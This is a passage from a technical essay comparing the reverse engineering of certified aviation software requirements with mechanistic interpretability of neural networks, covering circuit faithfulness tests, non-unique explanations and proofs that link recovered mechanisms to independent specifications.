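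Experts also have to see behaviour in the code that nobody asked for. Romanski and colleagues describe a door with an electric latch. After engineers replaced the latch with a faster one, it closed again before the door could swing open, so a programmer added a delay that held it open longer. This fixed the door, but nobody told the system's expert. The current now flowed for longer, which heated the wire and created a fire hazard. An analyst working from the code could have written an accurate requirement for the delay, and the software would have passed every test of it. Under the proposed procedure, the analyst would have to report the unexplained delay to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

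#### Requirements that only restate the code

Romanski and colleagues recommend rejecting low-level requirements that only restate the code. Tests based on them "exercise only the implementation", so they are poor at finding wrong, missing or unintended functions. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum, has a chapter on similar low-level requirements written in pseudo-code, an informal notation that resembles a programming language.

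For the leap-year program, a requirement that merely restates the code would be "return true if the year is divisible by 4". A tester using this requirement expects 2100 to be a leap year, so the faulty program passes. A better requirement would be "return true if February has 29 days in that year of the Gregorian calendar". The tester then looks up 2100 in a calendar and finds the fault.

The second requirement is better because its author added the word "Gregorian", which she could not have found in the code. If she had written "Julian", the requirement would have been just as abstract, but the program would have passed. Insisting on a more abstract requirement is still useful because it makes the author commit to a purpose that an expert can dispute. Romanski and colleagues note that engineers who know a system well may even write down the correct behaviour while reading faulty code, without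 changing the code. Comparing the requirement with the code later can then expose the fault, because the two don't match exactly.

A requirement can also be too far removed from the code for reviewers to judge whether one follows from the other. Romanski and colleagues therefore leave the right distance to engineering judgement.

### What certifiers and developers reported

The study's survey went out in July 2010 and received 162 responses about software. About 30% of respondents were certifiers, meaning staff of the authorities or engineers authorised to approve software on their behalf. The rest worked in industry. Respondents averaged 16 years' experience in software development, and 40% had worked on a project that used reverse engineering.

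About 18% of certifiers said they reject any project that contains reverse engineering, while 53% said they would accept one that met all of DO-178B's requirements. Developers reported that authorities had initially rejected fewer than 5% of their projects. In 38% of cases, though, the authority had asked for interpretations, constraints or documents beyond what DO-178B specifies. About 60% of developers had access to experts in the relevant field during the work, so authorities probably approved some projects that lacked such an expert, a role that Romanski and colleagues consider critical.

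These percentages are rough. The survey went to 3,995 addresses from several lists, including Verocel's internal one, and many people may have been on more than one list. The response rate was about 4%, or somewhat more once duplicates are removed. If all the certifiers answered the question about rejection, 18% would be about nine people. The survey also asked engineers whether reverse-engineered projects had more problems than others. Of the 47 who answered, 27 saw no difference, 13 saw more and 7 saw fewer, but Romanski and colleagues admit that the question could have meant problems with either the process or the software.

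### The errors that analysts found

Stronger evidence comes from 13 completed Verocel projects totaling about 250,000 lines of code, nearly all of it at Level A or B. Romanski and colleagues counted 2,064 serious problem reports, covering errors that engineers had to fix and errors they had to either fix or justify leaving alone. Of these, 1,464 (71%) were errors in the code.

| How engineers found the problem | All serious problems | Code errors |
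|---|---|---|
| Analysis, typically while writing one layer from another | 1,108 | 849 |
| Chance observation while working on something else | 168 | 108 |
| Review | 315 | 150 |
| Functional tests | 364 | 303 |
| Coverage analysis, which shows what code the tests have run | 87 | 38 |
| System tests | 22 | 16 |
| Total | 2,064 | 1,464 |

Verocel found 54% of all the serious problems and 58% of the code errors through analysis. The customers had debugged the software and tested it informally before Verocel received it. Explaining code in writing is evidently a good way to find mistakes in it.

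The 849 errors that the analysts found while working backwards from code are consistent with the circularity argument. The analysts found them by noticing that the code differed from what they expected, before they had a finished description to check it against. If an analyst had copied each error into the requirements, the later comparison would not have revealed any of them.

Some of those expectations came from general knowledge of programming. If a program sets aside ten storage positions numbered 0 to 9 and then loops from 1 to 10, an analyst can see the mistake without knowing what the program is for. Other expectations came from whatever requirements, specifications and descriptions the customer could supply with the source code. Errors in requirements, including requirements that had arrived with the code, accounted for 252 of the serious reports, or 12%. Romanski and colleagues don't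 divide the code errors by the kind of knowledge that exposed them, so their figures can't show how many an analyst would have found with the code alone.

The 13 projects also may not be typical. Verocel sells this service, and its president was the report's lead author. All 13 had won approval, so the data can't show when the method fails. Romanski and colleagues also made the sample more diverse by leaving out variants of the same customer's software.

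Their comparison with conventional development is even looser. They took a figure of 77 defects per 1,000 lines for US military software from statistics that Capers Jones published in 1997. They assumed that 13% of these were serious, or about ten, and compared this with an average of eight in Verocel's projects. The 13% came from separate figures for typical C programs. Verocel graded about half of its problem reports as serious, which suggests that the two scales differ. Jones also counted defects from the first requirements onwards, whereas Verocel started with code that already ran.

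The same method gives a figure of about one serious defect per 1,000 lines of conventional software in the first year after delivery. Verocel's customers reported no significant defects. That is encouraging, but Romanski and colleagues don't say how long or how heavily the customers used the software.

### Where the expectations came from in two projects

Romanski and colleagues also compared their procedure with two projects that authorities had already accepted. Verocel had worked on both, so the comparison checked its proposed rules against its own practice. The projects are more useful as detailed examples of what the analysts knew besides the code.

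Verocel produced the missing certification documents for AdaCore's Ada run-time library, a set of routines that programs in the Ada language need in order to run. The FAA accepted the result for use on the Boeing 787, in applications up to Level A. Verocel wrote the low-level requirements from the source code but based the high-level ones on the Ada 95 reference manual and a description of the permitted subset of the language. AdaCore staff then checked that the documents reflected what the library was intended to do. The manual defines how an Ada program should behave regardless of what this library does, so requirements based on it could expose an error in the library.

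Even so, a Verocel paper on the library's elementary mathematical functions acknowledged that reverse engineering could not supply a requirement for their precision. An analyst can measure how accurately a routine calculates a sine, but can't tell from the routine how accurate the aircraft needs it to be. The same is true of the 25 seconds in the collision-avoidance network.

The other project concerned two programmable logic devices, chips that engineers configure for a particular job, on a military aircraft. Verocel had planned only to verify them, but the customer's requirements proved inadequate, so Verocel took over writing the low-level ones. It worked from the chips' code, the existing high-level requirements and detailed specifications of the components the chips connected. The customer's expert left partway through, and the replacement knew the system less well. By then Verocel's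 engineers had learned enough about the platform to suggest changes themselves.

The chips expected certain pairs of signals in a fixed order, such as the data first and then a signal that the data was ready. If both arrived together, the chips treated them as if they had come in the right order. Verocel's reviewers asked for a minimum gap between the signals, because temperature and small differences between components can shift their timing. The customer was reluctant because the system worked well in the laboratory, and Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the customer dealt with the problem. The reviewers could not have taken this requirement from the code, which had no minimum gap. They asked for it because they knew how electronic components behave outside a laboratory.

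## What fidelity tests of neural-network mechanisms establish

Aviation analysts who write a requirement from code check it against that code. Similarly, researchers who propose a circuit to explain a neural network's behaviour run the circuit and compare its outputs with the whole network's. Interpretability papers call the resulting score faithfulness. The comparison is difficult because a circuit can't run on its own.

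### Running a circuit without the rest of the network

A circuit's components normally receive signals from all over the network. To test the circuit alone, researchers have to put something in place of the signals from outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe three common substitutes: zeros, the average signal over many prompts, or the signal that the network produced on some other prompt. Using another prompt's signals is called resampling. The test then has four steps:

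1. Run the intact network on a prompt and record the probability it gives to each possible output.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace every signal on a connection outside the circuit.
3. Let the circuit's components compute as usual from whatever they now receive.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

In one much-studied prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The network should continue with "Juana". A good circuit should favour "Juana" about as strongly as the intact network does, even when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

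The usual way to compare the probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(y) be the intact network's probability for output y, and q(y) the circuit's:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over all y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It grows as they move apart, and grows fastest when the circuit gives almost no chance to an output that is likely in the intact network. The faithfulness of a circuit C is the average divergence over a set of prompts x, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

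F(C) = − average over x of D(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))

A perfect score is therefore 0. The score depends only on the network's and the circuit's probabilities, not on the correct answer. Suppose the intact network gets the mango prompt wrong, giving 90% to "Kristi" and 10% to "Juana". A circuit with the same probabilities scores 0 on this prompt, while a circuit that gives 90% to "Juana", the correct answer, scores −1.76.

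Geng and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network. For 13 of their 14 tasks, the target is the network's own answer, "including its mistakes", so a circuit can score 100% only if it reproduces the network's errors.

The exception is the Greater-Than task, in which the network completes a span of years such as "from 1732 to 17". Any ending above 32 counts as correct, whatever the intact network would have output, so a circuit could score higher than the network by giving correct answers where the network errs.

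### When the score favours the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores are also less reliable measures of fidelity than one might expect. Geng and colleagues looked for pairs of equally large circuits where the circuit with the better KL score agreed less often with the intact network on new prompts. They used separate prompts to find, score and test the circuits, so reusing prompts across these steps does not explain their results.

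They ran four automatic methods for finding circuits, 30 times each on every task. Ten tasks used small artificial models with known mechanisms. The other four used ordinary pretrained language models, and gave these results under resampling:

| Discovery method | Pairs in which the worse circuit had the better score | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
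| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. With 100 test prompts per task, one percentage point is about one prompt, so some of these reversals may be chance. The two measures can also differ without either being wrong, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two outputs are nearly tied.

Other substitutes did far more damage. Geng and colleagues also made pairs by swapping components in and out of known circuits. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of these pairs under resampling. When they substituted zeros instead, this rose to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

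They attribute the reversals partly to the substitutes themselves, which give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. To test this, they took 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the intact network's signals. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made the score favour the better circuit, including on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per case, and a restored signal may carry information that the circuit could not have computed. The experiment therefore helps explain the reversals but does not provide a better test.

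Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which silencing one brain region immediately stops a zebra finch from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions too. Hu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing which of several accounts of what it does is correct.

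Some accepted circuits also match their networks poorly. The published circuit for how a small model completes the documentation of a Python function agreed with the intact model on only 34% of test prompts under resampling. If a developer adopted that circuit as the design, most of the disagreements would be errors in the description. Even a circuit that always gives the network's answer may use a different mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

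### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Suppose, though, that analysts have found the right mechanism. Arithmetic is a useful test case because everyone agrees on the answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the main example, the researchers found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with every component replaced by its average.

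This version of faithfulness depends on the right answer, since it measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct number. Nikankin and colleagues also searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they had to use arithmetic to choose their data before they had recovered a circuit.

Inside the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, but no general method of subtraction. One neuron is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or when both are the same. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they usually make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

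Researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types, each corresponding to a rule of thumb. To test whether a type mattered, they switched off all its neurons. On problems where its rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on other problems.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons promoted the correct number slightly less strongly. The sample and the difference are small, but the result suggests that the same mechanism produces both right and wrong answers.

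If the developer adopted this mechanism as the design, the rule would be to add up the contributions of all these neurons and output the number with the highest total. Llama3-8B would still be following this rule exactly when it got a subtraction wrong. Its answer to 226 minus 68 is wrong because the correct answer is 158, regardless of what Llama3-8B computes.

Pythia-6.9B, a weaker model in which the researchers found similar heuristics, answered only 4% of the subtractions correctly. Anyone who followed a complete and accurate description of how it subtracts would get the other 96% wrong.

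Even in arithmetic, someone has to specify what the model should compute. Nikankin and colleagues decided that division should drop the remainder, so 47 ÷ 4 is 11. A model that rounded to the nearest whole number would answer 12, which would be wrong only because of that decision.

### Shortcuts that nobody had forbidden

A defender of recovered designs could object that interpretability exposes faults that no requirement mentions. For example, nobody had written a requirement that a language model must not subtract by rules of thumb, yet many people who read about the mechanism will think less of the model's arithmetic, even before they see a wrong answer.

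But those readers expect a method of subtraction to work for any two numbers, as the one taught in schools does. Nikankin and colleagues make the same comparison. Someone who only wanted rough estimates might be content with rules of thumb that are right 96% of the time.

Suppose analysts find that a network for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays has a circuit that detects the small metal marker one hospital puts in the corner of its images. The marker helps predict pneumonia because that hospital treats the sickest patients. A doctor would call this circuit a fault, since the marker has nothing to do with a patient's lungs. If the network were meant to sort X-rays by hospital, the same circuit would be what its owner wanted. The description of the circuit is the same in both cases, so the doctor's judgment must depend on knowing what the network is for.

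The analysts' work is still valuable. Ordinary testing might never reveal the shortcut if the test images come from the same hospitals, because the marker would predict pneumonia there too. The analysts' description of the circuit let the doctor see the shortcut and object to it. Auditors who search a model for a hidden objective likewise need some view of what its objective should be.

The doctor can also turn her objection into a requirement, for example that removing the marker must never change the diagnosis. She thought of this requirement only because of what the analysts found, but its content comes from medicine, so it is an independent specification that the network can fail.

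### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

A fidelity test may also fail to pick out a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to work this out:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
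|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could produce the same outputs through different steps. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when only the first is true. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 when either is true.

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. They then read each circuit's neurons as logical steps like those in the table, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. When they repeated the search on many small networks, none had only one such explanation. Larger networks had more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced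 the number.

The choice of explanation matters if a developer adopts one as the design. Next year's network might match one of the 45,000 explanations and not another, so whether it complies would depend on which one the analyst happened to write down. The choice doesn't matter for predicting the current network's answers, and Méloux and colleagues mention the possible reply that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control.

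The choice matters even more when the explanations differ on untested inputs, as "closer than 3 miles" and "less than 25 seconds away" can. An analyst who picks one is choosing a safety requirement, perhaps without realising it. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help much because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

#### Larger models

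Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results on tiny networks may not carry over to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined this question in pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of the small groups of neurons that such studies would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

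Circuits can differ by more than a neuron or two. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two faithful circuits share few connections. Some of this variety may exist in the model itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has several pathways that write the same answer in parallel. In that case, each circuit is part of the mechanism, and it would be a mistake to present any one of them as the whole.

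A circuit's usefulness as a design document also depends on its level of detail, and neither circuits made of large components nor circuits made of single neurons are convenient for this purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five language models. Circuits made of large components were much the same for every task, so one could learn little from them about any particular task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

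#### Starting from the algorithm

Some researchers instead propose an algorithm first, then look for it in the network using a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the mango prompt, one variable might be the order of the names. To test the map, researchers set that variable to the value it would have for another sentence, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same answer.

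Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that every answer remains reachable from every layer.

The experiments also used untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the name task, yet a sufficiently complicated map still matched the algorithm to them with 100% accuracy. A developer could therefore pass that test with an untrained network.

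The result is less damaging than it sounds, because most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate or mirror the space of activations but not bend it. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues also found that the complicated maps failed on names missing from the maps' training data. They compare the perfect map in their proof to extreme overfitting, so testing on new data gives some protection against such maps.

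Researchers still dispute whether linear maps are enough. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also mislead researchers, by linking unrelated features so that they behave like the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, this made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

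#### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

A developer who wants to know whether a new network works like the old one may not need a unique description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare the internal activations of two networks directly. They tried this on the simple task of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each.

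All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them, but comparing their activations did. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs made up of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. Such a comparison could show that a retrained model has switched to a different mechanism.

### Activation patterns as specifications

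*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author as the misranking study, verifies networks that recognise handwritten digits against specifications recovered from those networks.

Verification tools usually check such a network around one known image at a time. If the image shows a 1, they try to prove that the network also labels every image within a small distance of it as a 1. The distance is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale where a change of 1 turns black into white. An annual competition for these tools used distances up to 0.05. Real images of the same digit are much further apart. In one example, the closest training image to a test image of a 1 was 0.53 away, while an altered image that the network misread as an 8 was only 0.2 from that training image, so any distance large enough to include the test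 image would also include the altered one.

Geng and colleagues therefore describe a digit by what happens inside the network. Each neuron in their networks is either active or inactive for a given image. They ran all the training images labelled 1 through the network and noted which neurons were active in at least 99% of them, and which were inactive in at least 99%. These neurons and their states form the pattern for 1. A tool called Marabou then proved this statement:

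for every input x, if x follows the pattern for 1, then the network labels x as 1

The pattern holds for 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test images labelled 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that it can serve to some extent as a machine-checkable definition of the digit.

The proof is sound and covers images nobody has seen, but it establishes which label the network gives an image, not which digit the image shows. Checking whether an image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already gives the label. The proof also applies to meaningless images that activate the right neurons.

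The pattern is more useful when engineers combine it with the older kind of check. Geng and colleagues took seven images with known misreadings nearby. For six of them, they proved that every image within a distance of 0.3 that also follows the pattern gets the right label. That distance is much larger than before, but it still includes the misread images, which the proof doesn't cover because they don't follow the pattern.

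#### What the labels contributed

The patterns depend on human labels as well as on the network. Geng and colleagues grouped the training images by those labels before looking for patterns, which gives the patterns some connection with real digits. For instance, 775 of the 980 test images of a 0 followed the pattern for 0, and only one image of any other digit did. An image that follows a digit's pattern is therefore very likely to show that digit, but the evidence for this is the count of labelled test images, not Marabou's proof.

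The same kind of proof would be possible if the labels were wrong. If whoever labelled the images had swapped 1 and 7 throughout, the network would have learned the swap, and the researchers could have found a pattern for "7" in images of a 1. Marabou could then have proved that the network labels every input with this pattern as 7.

Geng and colleagues also adjusted the patterns to suit the network. Their first pattern used only neurons that behaved the same way in all the training images of a 1. It fitted 99% of the test images, but Marabou found inputs that followed it and got a different label. They left the network unchanged and lowered the threshold to 99% of the training images, which added neurons to the pattern and made it stricter. The proof then succeeded.

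They treat a counterexample that looks like a proper digit as a possible sign of a weakness in the network, and they use a "garbage image" to refine the pattern. Somebody has to look at the image to decide which it is.

One test image has the official label 7 but follows the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the label, and say that people also find images like this one hard to tell apart. They may well be right, but the proof can't settle the question, because it holds whether the person who wrote the digit meant a 1 or a 7.

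## Using a recovered mechanism to prove an independent requirement

A recovered rule can also be a step in an argument without being the standard. Suppose aviation experts who have never examined the collision-avoidance network require a strong turn whenever an intruder is less than 20 seconds away. Analysts have found that the network advises a strong turn whenever an intruder is less than 25 seconds away. That rule covers every case under 20 seconds, so any network that follows it meets the experts' requirement.

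The same rule can also expose a fault. If pilots need 35 seconds, the rule does not meet that requirement, because it gives no strong turn at 30 seconds. Neither argument is circular, because the figures of 20 and 35 seconds came from people who know about flying.

### The two links

Let M be the network, D the recovered description and S the independent specification. Treat each as a set of input–output pairs: those the network produces, those the description allows and those the specification accepts. Then:

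M ⊆ D (the fidelity link: the network does only what the description allows)

D ⊆ S (the requirement link: everything the description allows is acceptable)

therefore M ⊆ S

Engineers establish the fidelity link by comparing the network, M, with the description, D, on every relevant input. This step doesn't use S, so on its own it is only the circular check. They establish the requirement link by comparing two written statements, D and S, without running the network. This is easier than checking M against S directly, provided D is much simpler than M. S must also have a separate origin, because a copy of D would satisfy the requirement link automatically.

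Both links can be approximate. Suppose M departs from D on at most 1% of inputs, and D allows something S forbids on at most 2%. Whenever M violates S, either M has departed from D or D itself allows the violation. Therefore:

P(M violates S) ≤ P(M departs from D) + P(D violates S) ≤ 1% + 2% = 3%

Out of 10,000 equally likely encounters, at most 100 fall in the first group and 200 in the second, so M meets S in at least 9,700. The two percentages must refer to the same distribution of inputs, so an engineer can't add 1% measured at cruising altitude to 2% measured near airports. The total also doesn't show where the failures are. If 2% of encounters are head-on, a network that meets S in 97% of encounters could still fail in every head-on one.

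A description can also be true but too loose to prove the requirement. Suppose another network always advises a strong turn at 36 seconds, but the analysts can establish only that it does so between 20 and 40. Their description allows a turn at 20 seconds, so it can't prove that pilots get the required 35. It doesn't show a fault either, since the network is safe. The engineer can test the network on the cases the description leaves open, or ask the analysts for a tighter description.

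### Loop invariants

Programmers have reasoned about ordinary programs in this way since the late 1960s. A loop is a set of instructions that a program repeats, and a loop invariant is a statement that is true before and after every repetition. This program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        i = i + 1
        total = total + i

The requirement, stated before anyone reads the code, is that for every whole number n from 0 upwards the program ends with total = n(n + 1)/2, the standard formula for this sum. An analyst then reads the code and proposes an invariant:

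total = i(i + 1)/2, and i ≤ n

She first checks that the invariant describes the program. It holds at the start, when total and i are both 0. If it holds before a repetition, the program raises i by 1 and adds the new value, which gives

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was below n before the repetition, it can't exceed n afterwards.

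She then checks that the invariant leads to the requirement. Because i keeps rising, the loop must eventually stop, and it stops only when i is no longer less than n. Since i can't exceed n, it must then equal n, so total = n(n + 1)/2. This proves the result for every n, which testing could not do.

Suppose the programmer had put the last two lines in the opposite order. The analyst would find the invariant total = i(i − 1)/2, which describes the faulty program just as accurately, so the fidelity link holds. But the requirement link fails, because this invariant gives a final total of n(n − 1)/2, which for n = 4 is 6 instead of 10.

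For the correct program, she might instead have proposed only that total is at least i. That is true, but it allows a final total of 5 when n is 4, so it neither proves the requirement nor reveals a fault.

It doesn't matter where the analyst got the invariant, because a wrong guess would have failed the first check and so couldn't have led her to prove anything false. Nimmer and Ernst similarly used rules inferred by Daikon to help ESC/Java rule out run-time errors, which are faults by a standard that didn't come from the program.

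### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this approach to small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They also checked the method on another 604 networks with lists of various lengths. The independent specification is the definition of the largest number.

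The networks relied on attention, a component that gives each number in the list a weight and passes on information mainly from those with the most weight. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so a number got roughly 480 times the weight of one five smaller. The largest number therefore usually dominated, almost regardless of the list's order, and the network copied it to the output.

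Each proof combined a calculation on a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the calculated figure could not exceed its true accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such strategies. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Use of the mechanism | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
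| Cubic | Separate the network into three paths, and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also group together numbers well below the largest, since they get little attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof works because, if one of these networks is right on all the simpler lists related to a given list, it must also be right on that list. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

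The networks were 99.92% accurate on average, but the proven lower bound averaged only 70.2% because the proof assumes the worst case wherever the description leaves something unexplained. Using the mechanism better can raise the bound. In one calculation, two terms depended on the same number, but a simple proof took the worst case of each term separately, even where no single number could produce both. Moving the shared part of one term into the other raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

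Brute force gives the best bound here, but it quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers and more than a billion billion lists of ten. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the brute-force proof only for lists of up to four numbers.

#### Errors that accumulate on paper

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is "compounding structureless errors". The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights. Each table is close to a simple pattern, with small leftovers that look like noise, and the product is also close to a simple pattern. But a proof that simplifies each table separately has to assume that the leftovers combine in the most harmful way. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound worthless. Multiplying out the tables avoids this, but uses up the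 computation that the proof was supposed to save. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

A formula that Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved with the proof checker Lean shows how quickly worst-case errors can grow through a network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Suppose layer i of the description differs from layer i of the network by at most εᵢ, and layer j can enlarge an existing difference by at most a factor Lⱼ. Then:

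total difference ≤ sum over all layers i of (εᵢ × the product of Lⱼ over every later layer j)

With 12 layers and an error of 0.01 in each, the limit is 0.12 if no layer enlarges differences. If every layer might double them, the limit is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048), or about 41. The real difference may still be tiny, but the proof can't rule out one close to 41.

Simplifying nothing keeps the errors small, but the resulting description is as complicated as the model and just as hard to check against a requirement. In Andric's experiments, for example, the extracted layers have the same structure as the originals and copy their weights, so they match closely on the recorded prompts.

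### An idealised network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the two links explicit. Their networks received two rearrangements of five objects and had to find the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs, and mathematics determines the right answer for each.

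The researchers turned their description of the mechanism into an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair, they calculated the idealised network's lead, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. They also calculated how much smaller the real network's lead could be, at most. If the idealised network's lead is 3 and the real network's lead is at most 2 smaller, the real network must still be right. If it could be 4 smaller, the proof doesn't establish whether the real network is right on that pair.

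Because of a symmetry in the mechanism, the idealised network has the same lead for every pair, so running it once is enough. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but 0% for about half, even though brute force measured an average accuracy of 100%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many lacked the mechanism they had described.

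Wu and colleagues also tried an earlier explanation of such networks, and it gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks. They still don't regard a bad bound as strong evidence against an explanation, since whoever turned it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. Experiments that altered the networks' activations had seemed to give the earlier explanation some support. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that could not have worked as the explanation described, and the results again seemed to support it. Their proof is therefore a more demanding test than the experiments, at least when it succeeds.

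### Towards larger models

The networks that Gross and colleagues studied have no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers in most transformers that process each position in a text separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined an MLP in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Its neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Knowing this let the researchers bound the MLP's error without running it on every possible input.

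In all these studies, people had to work out a proof for each task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to express the activations of many layers as a small set of features. If a is the model's output, d the output reconstructed from the features and y the correct output, then:

distance from a to y ≤ distance from a to d + distance from d to y

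The first distance on the right measures fidelity, and the second measures how well the reconstruction meets the requirement. So far the fidelity error is too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model, but the method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* establishes both links for the task of closing quotation marks, by changing the model. The requirement is a short program that picks a closing mark that matches the opening one. To make a model the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) easier to verify, the project removed some of its operations and replaced the attention components in the circuit with small programs. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. For a similar task with brackets, the project obtained an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention components, which hardly simplifies anything. In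 one small model, the verifier returned "unknown" on whether slight disturbances could change the answer, although nobody found one that did.

Other researchers have worked on one link at a time. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic checker for C-RASP, a small programming language that expresses the kinds of calculation transformers can do. The checker can test, for instance, whether a program accepts only text with correctly matched brackets. This would help with the requirement link if analysts could translate a trained network into C-RASP, but Jiang and colleagues learned their programs from examples instead. The checker also can't decide every such property, because no algorithm can.

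*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the fidelity link by proving that a circuit agrees with an image-recognition network throughout a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends an observation about an attention component from one input to a limited range around it, and reports that components that look identical on one input can behave differently across the range. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both mechanism-based proofs and methods for finding provably faithful circuits still work only on small models.

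### Guaranteed bounds for replacement networks

Analysts who study larger language models often examine a replacement network because the original's features are too entangled to interpret. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, represents a layer's activations as a short list of active features and reconstructs the activations from that list. Another, the transcoder, approximates an MLP's output. When someone reports that a model contains a feature for mould growth, that feature usually belongs to the replacement network.

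Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate guaranteed limits on how far a replacement can differ from the part of the model it stands for. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. Replace words in a sentence with synonyms and record the activations that result at a given layer.
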